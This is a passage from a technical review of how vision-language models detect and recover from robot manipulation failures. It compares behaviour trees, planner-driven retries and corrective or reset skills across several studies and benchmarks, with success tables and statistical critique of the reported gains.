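### Adding force and touch

Some conditions are hard to judge from any image. *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation* (Fakhruldeen, Nambiar and colleagues, 2025) describes condition nodes for a robot that screws caps onto sample vials and puts racks into holders. The nodes use small trained classifiers, one for each kind of sensor data, instead of a VLM. Each classifier votes for success or failure, and the node combines the votes using weights set by hand.

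They tested the classifiers and the combined checks on the robot with a mixture of good and bad outcomes:

| Condition | Colour image | Depth image | Force | Touch | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap sits properly on the vial | 88% | – | 96% | 82% | 94% |
| Cap is fully tightened | – | – | 94% | 76% | 100% |
| Rack is aligned with the holder | 95% | 80% | – | – | 95% |
| Rack is in the holder | 90% | – | 94% | – | 91% |

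Fakhruldeen and colleagues report that combining the senses improved the capping results by 11.7%, measured against the average single sense. The combination outperformed the best single sense on only one of the four conditions. A weighted vote between two senses can do little to improve on them, because if the weights differ, the result always matches the sense with the larger weight, and if they are equal, the node accepts a success indicated by either sense.

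The results more clearly support force sensing, which was the most accurate single sense wherever the researchers used it. They left out images when checking whether the cap was tight because even people could not tell from the images, so a better VLM would not solve that problem with the same camera. FailBench's detectors, which received only images, also did worst on assembling small parts.

In complete runs, the robot sealed 22 of 25 vials and inserted 23 of 25 racks. In two of the three capping failures, the tree reported success before the vial was sealed. This is the more dangerous kind of error because the vials may contain toxic chemicals. The classifiers also needed hundreds or thousands of labelled examples per condition, whereas Wake and colleagues could add a condition by writing a sentence.

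### Rewriting a failed branch

In *BTGenBot-2* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026), a small language model writes a new branch of the behaviour tree when an existing one fails. The model has one billion parameters and was trained on 5,204 pairs of task descriptions and trees. If a node fails and the tree's own retries and alternatives don't help, the system sends the model a record of the failure. A program checks that the new branch has valid syntax and uses only the robot's available actions, then adds it to the tree.

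The researchers tested this on 52 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. They also applied the same error recovery to Claude Opus 4.1, a general-purpose model from 2025. The table gives the number of tasks solved. "Any of three trees" counts a task if at least one of three separately generated trees works:

| Model | One tree | Any of three trees | One tree with error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
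| BTGenBot-2 | 44 | 46 | 47 |
| BTGenBot-2, given an example tree | 48 | 50 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34 | 38 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, given an example tree | 44 | 46 | 46 |

Error recovery helped in every case, but it solved at most two more tasks than generating three trees and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded. It also took fewer attempts, since one correction was usually enough. Some of the gain is unrelated to failures during a task, because "error recovery" here includes a check before execution that rejects malformed trees. Izzo and colleagues did not test this check separately from recovery during execution. On real robots, error recovery raised the number of easy tasks solved from 17 to 18 out of 18.

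The language model receives no images, so a node has to report the failure first. A VLM condition after each action could report failures such as a missed grasp.

### Grounding the tree before the robot starts

*CABTO* uses a VLM earlier, to prepare the conditions and actions from which a planner builds trees. The researchers call this grounding. It requires that the planner can solve every task with the available actions and that each action has the effects its description lists.

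A language model first proposes descriptions of the actions, and a planner tests whether they are sufficient. With GPT-4o, the proposals covered every task in a set 50% of the time, rising to 90% with feedback from the planner on what was missing. GPT-4o then writes control code for each action, using a separate vision model to locate points such as handles, and a simulator checks the result. Across five common actions, the code worked in 44% of trials without feedback from execution and in 62% with feedback and up to three attempts, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

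If no code works, the description may be wrong. For example, it may lack a precondition. GPT-4o repaired such descriptions in 44% of trials without feedback from the simulator and 74% with feedback. It did worst on a description that still listed an object at its old location after a move, which it repaired in 40% of trials with feedback.

This preparation can prevent planning failures, but the VLM does not monitor the robot afterwards, so detecting a missed grasp would still require a separate check. All the experiments took place in a simulator, which can reliably determine whether an action had its intended effect.

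### A third answer: "uncertain"

Safronov and colleagues let a condition node return "unknown", and the robot then tries to find out more. In *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation*, Cuzzocrea, Iannotti and colleagues (2026) let a VLM answer "satisfied", "violated" or "uncertain". Their two-armed robot works through a plan in stages, without a behaviour tree. The VLM checks each stage's preconditions before it starts and its postconditions afterwards.

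A stage counts as violated if any of its conditions is violated. If none is violated but at least one is uncertain, the system builds a new description of the objects and their relations and asks the VLM again with this additional evidence. If a condition is still uncertain after a limited number of attempts, the system counts this as a failure. After a failed action, the system can repeat the stage, change how the robot performs it, or make a new plan.

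The researchers compared this with a simpler system that used the same planner but judged each stage only as a success or failure and replanned after every failure. In 20 runs of each of nine tasks, the full system succeeded 152 times out of 180 and the simpler one 144 times, a difference that chance could explain. The full system also needed fewer model queries in some tasks. When the robot missed a bottle, for example, the full system averaged 8.1 queries instead of 10 because the robot could usually just repeat the grasp.

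That saving comes from the choice of recovery. Cuzzocrea and colleagues do not report how often the VLM answered "uncertain" or what happened when it did, so the benefit of allowing that answer is unknown. The checks were correct in 89% to 100% of calls, depending on the task, and took 4 to 7 seconds on average.

In a behaviour tree, the extra look could come before the robot repeats the action:

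```
Fallback
├── Condition: does the VLM answer "satisfied"?
└── Sequence
    ├── Condition: is its answer "uncertain"?
    ├── Action: photograph the hole from another angle
    └── Condition: does the VLM now answer "satisfied"?
```

If the VLM's answer about the peg is still uncertain, this branch fails and the usual retry begins. Under Suzuki and colleagues' rule, the retry would start immediately. Taking the extra photograph is safer but adds a few seconds.

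This works only if the VLM expresses its doubt. The success detector's prompt in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* also allows the answer "uncertain", and allows "yes" only if every criterion for success holds. In FailBench, Gemma often identified the doubtful point in its reasoning before wrongly answering "success", so a third option might prevent some of those errors.

*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) checks the VLM's answer even when the VLM seems sure. It puts the same question to the VLM in five different wordings and takes the majority answer. If the answers largely agree, it asks whether the view is good enough to accept the result, and moves the camera if not, because a hidden peg could produce five identical wrong answers. In *TrySee* (2026), the VLM starts with the ordinary images and can request more, with particular objects marked,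 until it has enough information. *TrySee* avoids sending all the marked images at once because the VLM may then attend to the wrong objects.

### What the tree adds to a script with retries

The core of the smoothie tree could also be a short script:

```
for each action:
    repeat up to 3 times:
        run the policy
        if the VLM confirms the result, go to the next action
    if no attempt worked, call a person and stop
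```

The script would run the same policies and send the VLM the same questions in the same order, so it should complete the task as often as the tree does. Like the tree, a script can use a different policy for each action.

A tree is more practical than the simple script above when something unexpected happens during a later step. *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a robot that tries up to three times to pick up an object while its tree keeps checking the battery. If the battery runs low, the robot goes to charge and then resumes its task without repeating completed steps. The script would need a separate monitor and a record of its progress to do this.

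A VLM is too slow to check a tree's conditions constantly, so Wake et al. and Suzuki et al. query it only at particular points. The tree therefore loses much of its ability to react. For example, if someone removed a banana from the blender while the robot was closing the lid, the check on the lid would not detect that the banana was missing.

*Video-to-BT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses faster vision programs so that the tree can still check its conditions on every tick. A VLM helps build the tree from a video of a person assembling gears. During execution, tracking programs update a record of where the parts are, and the tree checks its conditions against this record. If someone pulls out a gear the robot has already inserted, the system returns to that stage and replans it.

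On tasks of up to five steps, the robot succeeded on average in more than 80% of undisturbed runs and more than 60% of disturbed ones. When someone undid an earlier step, it recovered in 84% of cases in the shorter tasks and 75% in the longer ones, where the tracking programs lost or confused parts more often. The record can also be wrong because the system adds an action's intended effect to it whenever the action returns success, so a gear that was never properly inserted could still count as inserted. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the tree with a script.

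In the closest comparison, *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) ran the same robot skills in behaviour trees and state machines, without a VLM. A state machine is a program that lists a robot's possible states and the transitions between them. The robot behaved the same way in both. A state machine that only followed the sequence of actions could recover only by starting again, but one with transitions for handling failures could react as the tree did.

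The main difference was how much work the program took to maintain. By the researchers' formula, a tree with ten actions has about 69 graphical elements. A fault-tolerant state machine with ten states has about 54 if no state connects directly to all the others, but 144 if every state does. The tree is therefore easier to extend when the robot must be able to interrupt many actions, for example to recharge, but it is not simpler for every task.

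Evidence from practice does not clearly favour behaviour trees over state machines either. *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022) found similar structures and patterns of code reuse in open-source projects using either one. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) kept a tree-shaped program but dropped the standard reports of success, failure and running. It found that overlapping actions, retries and manual stepping were more important for getting a humanoid through doors than following the standard design.

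Language models may also be better at writing one format than another. In *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning*, Ratnayake, Pritchard and colleagues (2026) had language models write state machines for navigation tasks. This approach produced valid plans more often than BTGenBot, which writes behaviour trees and is the predecessor of BTGenBot-2. The comparison covered generating a plan, not recovering from a failed grasp.

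None of these studies compares a tree with a script that has the same policies, VLM questions and number of attempts. There is little reason to expect the two to differ in task success when nothing disturbs the run. A more informative test would undo an earlier step while the robot is working on a later one, and give the tree a check fast enough to detect the change.

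## Trials in which a model tells a planner to advance, retry or replan

In a behaviour tree, the robot's responses to a failed check are set before the task starts. Other systems let a planner choose the response. The planner is usually a language model that splits an instruction into steps and passes them one at a time to a skill or learned policy. After each check, it advances to the next step, retries the current one or writes a new plan. Such a system can fail because the plan is wrong, the check is wrong or the robot cannot carry out the step. Researchers can find the weak part by improving one part and leaving the others unchanged.

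### DoReMi: checking constraints during a step

*DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an early system of this kind, which Code-as-Monitor later outperformed. A language model writes the plan along with constraints for each step. If the robot must stack a brown, a red and a green block in that order, the step of placing the green block on the red one has the constraint that the red block is on the brown one. BLIP-2, an early VLM, checks the constraints against the camera image every 0.2 seconds and answers yes or no. In one run, the red block came off the brown one while the robot was placing the green block. The robot abandoned the step, and the language model planned to put the red block back first.

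In a simulated stacking test, the gripper could drop a block at any moment and could release it up to three centimetres off target. The table gives success over 48 runs per system in the hardest version:

| System | Success |
|---|---|
| Follows the plan without checks | 21% |
| Repeats each step until the VLM reports success | 33% |
| Replans after each step from the VLM's description of the scene | 34% |
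| DoReMi | 55% |
| Replans after each step with perfect information | 64% |

Repeating steps accounts for 12 of the 34 percentage points that DoReMi gained over the unchecked plan. Repeating the latest step could not help more because a collapsed stack has to be rebuilt from the bottom. Replanning from the VLM's own description worked no better than repeating, but the same kind of planner reached 64% with perfect information, so it could recover if it learned what had happened. The rest of DoReMi's gain combines the effects of replanning and interrupting steps early. Interrupting early also saves time, which mattered because any run longer than 20 seconds counted as a failure.

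Checking during a step helped most clearly in a task where a simulated humanoid walked towards a finish line with obstacles in the way. With the most obstacles, DoReMi, which checks during each step, succeeded in 90% of runs. A robot that received perfect information only after each step succeeded in 40%, the same as a robot with no checks, because the information arrived after the collision.

When the humanoid had to collect several kinds of food, BLIP-2 often misjudged the crowded scenes. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it on 128 labelled images, which raised its balanced accuracy on this task from 0.75 to 0.96. With the same planner and skills, task success in the hardest simulated version rose from 37% to 91%. On a real humanoid, success rose from 20% to 90% for collecting food and from 20% to 80% for stacking blocks. These real-robot percentages are all multiples of ten, so each task probably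 had only about ten runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

### AHA and Guardian connected to planners

Duan and colleagues connected AHA, their VLM trained on simulated failures, to PRoC3S, a planning system in which a language model writes a program that generates candidate plans. PRoC3S tries up to 100 of these plans in a simulator before the robot moves. AHA explained why candidates had failed and judged whether a plan that passed the simulator's checks would achieve the instruction. Over three tasks with ten trials each, success was 36.7% higher with AHA than with GPT-4o in the same role, which matches 11 more successes in 30 trials. The checks took place before execution, so this result concerns planning failures.

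AHA also replaced GPT-4V in Manipulate-Anything, a system that generates robot demonstrations, where it checked each step and decided whether the robot should continue or repeat it. Average success on four simulated tasks rose by 5%, or about five of the 100 episodes, which could easily be chance. The paper's headline gain of 21.4% over GPT-4 models is the average of these two results and that of a third experiment, in which AHA's feedback improved the rewards used to train policies but did not correct a robot during a task. All three experiments compare AHA with other VLMs, and none includes a version without a VLM, so they do not measure how much checking helps.

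Pacaud and colleagues tested 3D-LOTUS++, which combines a language-model planner with a learned policy, with and without Guardian. Guardian checked the plan and the result of each step. If it found a failure, it sent its written reasoning back to the planner, and the system could retry up to three times. Over ten simulated tasks with 100 episodes each, Guardian raised average success from 45% to 54%. About half of this gain came from two tasks. Success at sliding a block to a target rose from 7% to 31%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 54% to 75%.

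The researchers also used a real arm to put food in a box, arrange fruit on plates and stack cups. Adding up the three tasks gives 60 undisturbed runs and 60 in which a person moved or swapped objects:

| Verifier | Successes, undisturbed | Successes, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| InternVL3 without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| InternVL3 trained on failures, answer only | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
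| Guardian, which also writes its reasoning | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

In disturbed runs, even the untrained VLM added 16 successes, more than half of the 29 that Guardian added. The gain formula predicts this for a robot that usually fails. In undisturbed runs, the untrained VLM reduced successes by six and Guardian increased them by ten. Either change could be due to chance, but Guardian's lead of 16 successes over the untrained VLM probably is not. Both were allowed to retry equally often, so this lead comes from better verdicts or more useful explanations.

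The explanations may have contributed little. Guardian succeeded eight more times in 120 runs than the trained version that gave only an answer, a difference that could be due to chance. No version simply repeated every step, so it is unknown how much retrying alone helped.

### LADDER: the same trigger with and without a check

A planner can help even if nothing checks its steps, because a policy may manage "put the carrot on the plate" but not an instruction that names five objects. *LADDER*, a benchmark released in October 2026, lets researchers separate this effect from that of checking. Its 145 simulated tasks have one to ten steps each, and each step moves one object to one place. Most of the longer tasks extend a shorter one in the same scene. Each system attempts 2,024 episodes in three sets of tasks, two with a small WidowX arm and one with a larger Franka arm.

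Five of the systems use the same frozen policies, which are π0.5 on the Franka and a similar model on the WidowX. They differ in how they decide to move on:

| System | When it starts the next step | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | It receives the whole instruction at once | 11.0% |
| Timer | After a fixed interval | 18.4% |
| Gripper trigger | When the gripper has closed for a while and reopened | 21.7% |
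| Gripper trigger with a VLM check | Same trigger, but only if the VLM finds the step complete; otherwise it retries | 25.0% |
| Perfect check | When the simulator confirms the step | 29.6% |

In the middle three systems, a VLM planner writes the list of steps once, at the start. Gemini 3.7 Flash does the checking. The perfect check also receives the correct list of steps, so it removes planning errors too.

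The most informative comparison is between the gripper trigger with and without the check, where checking and retrying raised success by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.4 to 5.3). Splitting the task and detecting the end of each attempt had already raised success by almost 11 points. A trial that compared only the policy alone with the complete system would therefore make the check's contribution look about four times as large as it was.

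On instructions such as "put everything except the eggplant on the plate", the whole gain came from the planner splitting the instruction into several that the policy could follow. The policy alone succeeded in 0.6% of these episodes, the trigger without a check in 39.9% and the trigger with a check in 39.3%.

Even the 3.4 points do not isolate what a verdict adds to plain retrying, because on the WidowX only the checked system gets second attempts. The unchecked trigger moves on and never returns to a step it missed. The check raised success on the WidowX from 21.5% to 25.2% in one set of tasks and from 16.2% to 24.2% in the other. On the Franka, the unchecked trigger restarts the whole plan after the last step, so it retries everything blindly. It succeeded in 28.1% of episodes, against 25.6% with the check. That difference is well within chance, and the two systems had slightly different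 timing rules, but there is no sign on the Franka that knowing which step had failed was better than repeating the plan.

Success falls steeply as tasks get longer. Combining the three sets of tasks gives these rates:

| Steps | Policy alone | Trigger | Trigger with VLM check | Perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4% | 81.3% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 54.9% | 58.4% | 64.7% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 28.9% | 36.0% | 42.9% |
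| 5 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

On one-step tasks, the policy alone did slightly better than the checked system. The gap was five of 96 episodes, so it may be chance. Wrong verdicts are unlikely to have caused it, because the system scored the same 80.2% with a perfect check. A check also had little to add, because a policy with a single instruction already retries until time runs out.

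The success rate falls faster with task length than it would if the steps were independent. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, about a third of the five-step tasks would succeed, but only 11.1% did with a perfect check. Later steps may be harder because the table holds more objects and earlier movements have disturbed them. Longer tasks also include harder instructions, such as moving an object to a plate and then to a towel.

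Another system in the benchmark, VoLo, writes a new plan for the remaining steps when a step fails, up to three times. It succeeded in 25.3% of episodes, about the same as retrying the failed step. VoLo's calls to the VLM cost about $0.17 per episode, compared with $0.045 for the trigger with a check. The original plan was usually right on these tasks, so rewriting it rarely changed what the robot had to do.

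### Replacing the learned policy

GPT-Policy, the most successful system in LADDER, uses no learned policy. GPT-6 Astra receives a camera image, issues one command, such as moving the gripper to a position or closing it, and then receives a new image, which lets it check the result before choosing the next command. GPT-Policy succeeded in 62.0% of all episodes, 51.9% of five-step episodes and 39.0% of ten-step episodes.

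GPT-Policy made about 52 model calls per episode, which cost $4.02, or $6.49 per successful episode. One complete run of the benchmark cost $8,134. These figures are upper bounds because they ignore any discount for repeated input. The trigger with a VLM check cost about $0.18 per success, not counting the computing for its policy. GPT-Policy also had advantages that a real robot would lack. The simulator gave it exact depth measurements and paused while the model was working, so slow answers used up none of the robot's time.

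A cheaper system, PSP-Agent, better indicates the value of replacing the policy because it uses the same Gemini model as the VLM check. Gemini lists the steps and calls ready-made movements such as "pick and place". A program usually checks the result from the depth image, for example by testing whether the object has left its original position. After a failure, Gemini can choose a different movement, such as pushing an object that is too wide to grasp. PSP-Agent succeeded in 40.1% of episodes, at $0.33 per success. Its success rate was 10.5 percentage points higher than that of the learned policies with a perfect check, although it too had exact depth measurements in simulation.

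The researchers then tested three of the systems on real arms, with depth estimated from camera images:

| Tasks | Policy alone | Trigger with VLM check | PSP-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX, one step | 16 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| WidowX, two or three steps | 1 of 84 | 26 of 84 | 64 of 84 |
| Franka, two to five steps | 2 of 36 | 21 of 36 | 27 of 36 |

The improvement over the policy alone is large on both arms. But the researchers did not test the trigger with the check removed on real robots, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from checking and how much from splitting the task. In simulation, most of the gain came from splitting, and the same may be true on the real robots.

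Two facts make PSP-Agent's result on the Franka less certain. It had nearly twice as much time as the other systems on the five-step task. The researchers also ran that task twice, recorded no reason for the repeat, and left out the first run, which had no successes in 12 attempts. Counting the first run instead of the second would reduce PSP-Agent's total from 27 to 24. Its lead on the WidowX is much larger and does not depend on which run is counted. The real-arm trials did not include GPT-Policy.

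### A check that undoes correct movements

A false alarm in LADDER mostly wastes time. False alarms do more harm when the robot responds by moving something that was already in the right place. This happened in *Replanning Human–Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision–Language Models* (Kato, Kiyokawa and colleagues, 2026), in which a humanoid held an aluminium frame while a person attached a bracket. The person could give instructions such as "move a little more to the left", and a VLM then chose a new grasp from about 15 that the robot could reach.

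The system uses a VLM for two checks. Before the robot moves, an internal check tests whether the chosen grasp fits the instruction, for example whether it lies further to the left as instructed. Afterwards, an external check compares images from before and after the movement. If the external check reports a failure, the system chooses another grasp and moves again. After three reported failures for one instruction, it stops trying.

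In simulation, the researchers tested each combination of checks on 20 sequences of five adjustments. They repeated this with OpenAI's o4-mini and with GPT-5.4-mini, which they ran both with and without reasoning. The table gives the share of the 100 adjustments that succeeded:

| Checks | o4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning | GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 99% | 87% |
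| Internal only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| External only | 61% | 100% | 83% |
| Both | 72% | 100% | 94% |

Turning on both checks lowered success from 94% to 72% with o4-mini and raised it from 87% to 94% with GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. These changes combine the effects of the two checks. Adding the external check to the internal one lowered success from 100% to 72% with o4-mini and raised it from 89% to 94% with GPT-5.4-mini. Using the external check alone lowered success with both models. The harm with o4-mini is clear, but the gain of five adjustments in 100 with GPT-5.4-mini could be chance.

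With the internal check on, o4-mini made no mistakes, so the external check could only make the results worse. Kato and colleagues attribute the decline to images in which a correct change of grasp was hard to see. When the check wrongly reported a failure, the robot moved away from the right grasp. The system also replaced the "before" image after every reported failure, so the VLM could be left without an image of where the movement had started.

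In a separate test, the researchers presented the external check with ten deliberate errors, such as an instruction to move left followed by no movement, and it detected all ten. The test included no successful cases, so it could not reveal false alarms.

On the real robot, with o4-mini and both checks, 10 of 15 grasp adjustments succeeded. The researchers attributed the failures to the arm often hiding the frame from the camera, which made the external check reject correct movements. They did not test the real robot without that check, though it might have done better. The robot fetched the right screwdriver in all eight first requests but in only six of eight requests to swap it, apparently because a white handle blended into the background. Choosing and checking a grasp took o4-mini about 30 seconds before the robot moved, a delay that a co-worker would notice.

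### Planner, check or hand

The weak part differs between these systems, and it shows in what happened when researchers changed one part:

| System | Change | Success | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi, collecting food in simulation | VLM fine-tuned for the check | 37% to 91% | Check |
| Dual correction with o4-mini | External check removed | 72% to 100% | Check |
| LADDER, learned policies | VLM check and plan made perfect | 25.0% to 29.6% | Hand |
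| LADDER, Gemini as planner | Learned policy replaced by ready-made movements | 25.0% to 40.1% | Hand |

The "hand" is whatever moves the arm, either a learned policy or a set of programmed movements. DoReMi's robots usually succeeded when they retried a dropped or missed grasp, so when the model correctly detected a failure, the robot nearly always repaired it. LADDER's learned policies often failed again at the same step. The chance that another attempt works, r in the gain formula, was therefore high for DoReMi and low for LADDER's policies.

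In LADDER, the unchecked gripper trigger left 32.6% of all steps unfinished by moving on too early. The VLM check reduced this to 3.4%. Yet the total share of unfinished steps fell only from 55.5% to 53.1%, because the policy failed at most of the steps that the system no longer abandoned. Retrying also used up time. On one set of WidowX tasks, the system with a perfect check never reached 43% of the steps because it was still repeating earlier ones.

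More time would probably not have helped much. Across all the systems, half of the failed episodes completed no further step after the first 28% of the time allowed. In the videos that the researchers inspected, the learned policies often moved aimlessly while trying to reach an object. A supervisor that can only order another attempt is of little use in such cases, whereas skipping the step would at least let the robot try the later ones. The perfect check did this on the Franka and left fewer than 8% of the steps unreached.

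Over 23,145 checks, the VLM recognised only 62% of the completed steps, although 89% of the steps it reported as complete really were. It was therefore biased towards "not finished", whereas the best detectors in FailBench were biased towards "success". The prompt may explain the difference, because it tells the VLM to count the objects in place and ignore any that the gripper still holds. This bias suits a system in which a false alarm usually only wastes time, but it would suit the assembly robot badly.

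Newer models would not have changed the results much. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each had a balanced accuracy of 0.78 or 0.79 at judging whether a step was complete in 562 still images from LADDER. GPT-6 Astra was better at recognising completed steps, and Gemini at recognising unfinished ones. The models did worse when they had to judge every step of a task from one image, and the best model got all the steps right in 71% of images.

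Planning rarely limited performance, as the best VLMs split 93% of the instructions into exactly the right steps. The exception was TiPToP, which computes the complete sequence of movements in advance and then carries it out without checks. It found no plan for about half of the steps and succeeded in only 9.4% of episodes. Checking individual steps misses mistakes that involve the whole task. In 32% of the failed episodes of tasks with a required order, every object was in the right place but the robot had broken the order or another rule.

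Completion checks matter more when the robot is better at carrying out steps. PSP-Agent left only about 37% of its steps unfinished, and it had wrongly recorded close to half of those as complete and never returned to them.

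## Trials in which a model corrects or rescues a learned policy

To help policies that keep failing at the same step, as LADDER's did, some researchers let the supervisor give the robot something new, such as a movement, recovery skill or goal. Gains in this section are in percentage points, even where the papers use a percent sign.

### A corrective movement

"Move the gripper left to line up with the cube" does not tell a robot how far to go. Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *FailSafe*, therefore trained a VLM to output the movement itself. They generated the training data in ManiSkill, where a motion planner completes a task by moving the gripper through a series of target poses. FailSafe shifts or turns one of these poses, or freezes the arm for a while. If the task then fails, the program looks for movements that would have saved it:

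1. It takes a pose P_d from the failed run, no earlier than the tenth step, because a deviation is hard to see before then.
2. It picks a random pose P_c from the same stage of the correct run. It leaves out the last few steps of that stage, so that the gripper does not hit the object on the way.
3. It calculates the correction ΔA = P_c − P_d, which has seven numbers for position, rotation and gripper.
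4. It replays the task, moving the arm to P_d, then to P_c, then through the remaining poses. It keeps the correction only if the task now succeeds.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, a VLM with seven billion parameters, on about 131,000 failures with corrections from three tasks with cubes, plus 56,000 examples without a failure. During a run, the policy pauses after every ten steps while the VLM checks for a failure. If it detects one, it names the type and outputs a correction, which the arm carries out before the policy continues.

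The table gives success without and with the VLM. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that outputs several actions at once.

| Policy | Pick cube | Push cube | Stack cube | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 88% / 88% | 52% / 64% | 96% / 96% | 78.7% / 82.7% | 4.0 |
| OpenVLA | 28% / 48% | 4% / 24% | 12% / 40% | 14.7% / 37.3% | 22.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 84% / 96% | 88% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 90.7% / 98.7% | 8.0 |

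Each average covers 75 runs, so the reported gain of "up to 22.6%" is 17 more successes for OpenVLA. That is well beyond chance and brings OpenVLA to 2.5 times its original success rate. OpenVLA-OFT gained six successes and π0-FAST only three, which is weak evidence of any benefit. The VLM also helped OpenVLA-OFT with objects absent from the VLM's training, raising average success from 53.3% to 70.7%. On a different arm, average success rose from 85.3% to 92.0%, and all of that gain came from stacking.

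On 1,712 test examples, the VLM detected whether a failure had occurred with 0.91 accuracy, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-VL always answered "no failure" and scored 0.24, so about 76% of the examples were failures, and a program that always answered "failure" would have scored higher than GPT-4o. The VLM's corrections had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 with the reference movements, where 1 means the same direction. This measure ignores the size of a movement, which Kwon and colleagues found to be crucial.

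Lin and colleagues did not compare the VLM's corrections with random or fixed movements, so it is unclear how much the particular correction matters. In the example they describe, OpenVLA had almost frozen at the start, and the VLM's movement got it going again. A movement in another direction might have done the same. The method also cannot fix errors such as picking up the wrong object.

### Reset skills for a disturbed scene

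*FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates failures that need another try from failures that need a reset. If the objects are still in a workable arrangement and only the arm is in an unusual position, the robot can retry. If an object has jammed or fallen over, the robot has to repair the scene first, since a small movement will not stand a toppled cup upright.

FLARE trains the policy itself to retry. In ordinary demonstrations, the arm's position shows how far the task has progressed, so a policy may learn to place an object whenever the arm is above the target, even if the gripper is empty. To break this link, FLARE inserts random movements of up to half a metre and 45 degrees between the steps of a demonstration, each followed by a movement to the start of the next step. The policy trains on this second movement and the next step, but not on the random movement.

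For resets, the researchers ran this policy for hundreds of episodes. Gemini 2.5 Pro used videos of the failures to identify when each one happened and which object needed resetting. People then recorded 20 repairs per object from these failed scenes, and a program expanded them to 500. Each reset skill has its own set of LoRA weights for π0.5.

While the robot works, a VLM monitors the scene by answering a multiple-choice question. In a task with three interlocking pieces, the possible answers are that the T-shaped block is tilted or stuck, that the U-shaped block is out of place, or that the robot should carry on. If a block needs resetting, the system loads the weights for the matching reset skill, then returns to the task once the VLM confirms that the scene is in order.

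Over nine simulated tasks with 50 trials each, average success was 72.2% for π0.5 and 84.0% for FLARE, a gain of 11.8 points. Most of this gain probably came from the training and not from the supervisor. On four of the tasks, with 200 trials per version, Zhao and colleagues tested the parts separately:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60.5% |
| Reset skills only | 65.5% |
| Retry training only | 70.0% |
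| Both | 73.5% |
| Both, with a person choosing the reset | 80.5% |

Retry training alone accounts for 9.5 of the 13 points. Adding the monitor and reset skills brought seven more successes in 200 trials, which could easily be chance. The success rate rose another 7 points when a person chose the resets, so a better monitor might help, but that difference is not conclusive either.

Some reset skills were also unreliable. The robot reset a coffee machine's lid in 84% of trials but a coffee pod in 24%, because it often had to grasp a toppled pod, turn it and set it upright. It reset the T-shaped block in 88% of trials and the U-shaped block in 20%. The chance that a rescue works, r in the gain formula, therefore depends heavily on which object has moved.

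On a real arm, FLARE stacked three blocks in 30 of 40 trials, compared with 25 for π0.5, and inserted a U-shaped block in 22 of 40, compared with 18. Nine more successes in 80 trials are encouraging but could be due to chance, and these trials did not measure the effects of resets and retry training separately.

### Recovery skills from a digital twin

People had to demonstrate every reset in FLARE. In *Recova*, an AI agent that writes code develops many of the recovery skills in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot's workstation. The agent adjusts the objects' positions and contact properties until a recorded robot movement, replayed in the twin, matches the real camera images. It then attempts the task. When it fails, it names a recovery, such as "push the stuck ring down", then writes and tests a program for it. Successful recoveries also become training data for a recovery policy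 separate from the task policy. Across four tasks, the agent developed 25 skills.

On the real robot, Gemini 3.8 Flash checks for problems every ten seconds and takes a median of 4.5 seconds to answer. If the task has stalled but the scene is intact, a person finishes the task by remote control. If the scene is disturbed and the recovery policy has a suitable skill, the policy has up to 50 seconds to repair the scene, and a person takes over if it fails. The system adds human demonstrations and verified recoveries to the training data for the next round, which is a form of the DAgger training method. One operator can supervise four workstations because the robots need help only occasionally.

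The researchers tested each version 20 times per task on two-armed robots:

| Version | Pencil box | Stack rings | Draw tile | Discard tile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task policy | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 19 of 80 |
| After DAgger training | 14 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 62 of 80 |
| With recovery skills too | 17 | 18 | 18 | 17 | 70 of 80 |

Average success rose from 23.8% to 77.5% with further training, and to 87.5% when recovery skills were added. The 53.7-point gain from training is too large to be chance, but the 10-point gain from recovery skills is only eight more successes and could still be chance. Success improved on all four tasks, most of all on ring stacking and pencil packing, where one misplaced object blocks the remaining steps.

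The figures on human help over time come from one task, drawing a mahjong tile. People took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of data collection and in none of seven in the fourth. The fall is too large to be chance, but with only seven episodes in the fourth round, the true takeover rate by then could still have been as high as about 35%. Much of the fall came from a better task policy, which completed one of eight episodes at first and six of seven by the end. People still had to help in a later 14-minute session with all four workstations, in which the task policy completed 22 of 31 episodes and human control took up 11% of the robots' combined time.

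In simulation, *Recova* averaged 78.8% on LIBERO-Pro, which moves objects or changes the instruction, and 64.9% on MolmoSpaces, a set of varied household scenes. These scores are 7.1 and 26.9 points above the best published results in the comparison. *Recova* used a MolmoAct2 policy here, a type with published scores of 33.5% and 36.0% on the two benchmarks. The recovery programs may therefore have raised the scores a great deal, but they often started only when the policy ran out of time, and they could finish the task themselves.

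### New goals for existing skills

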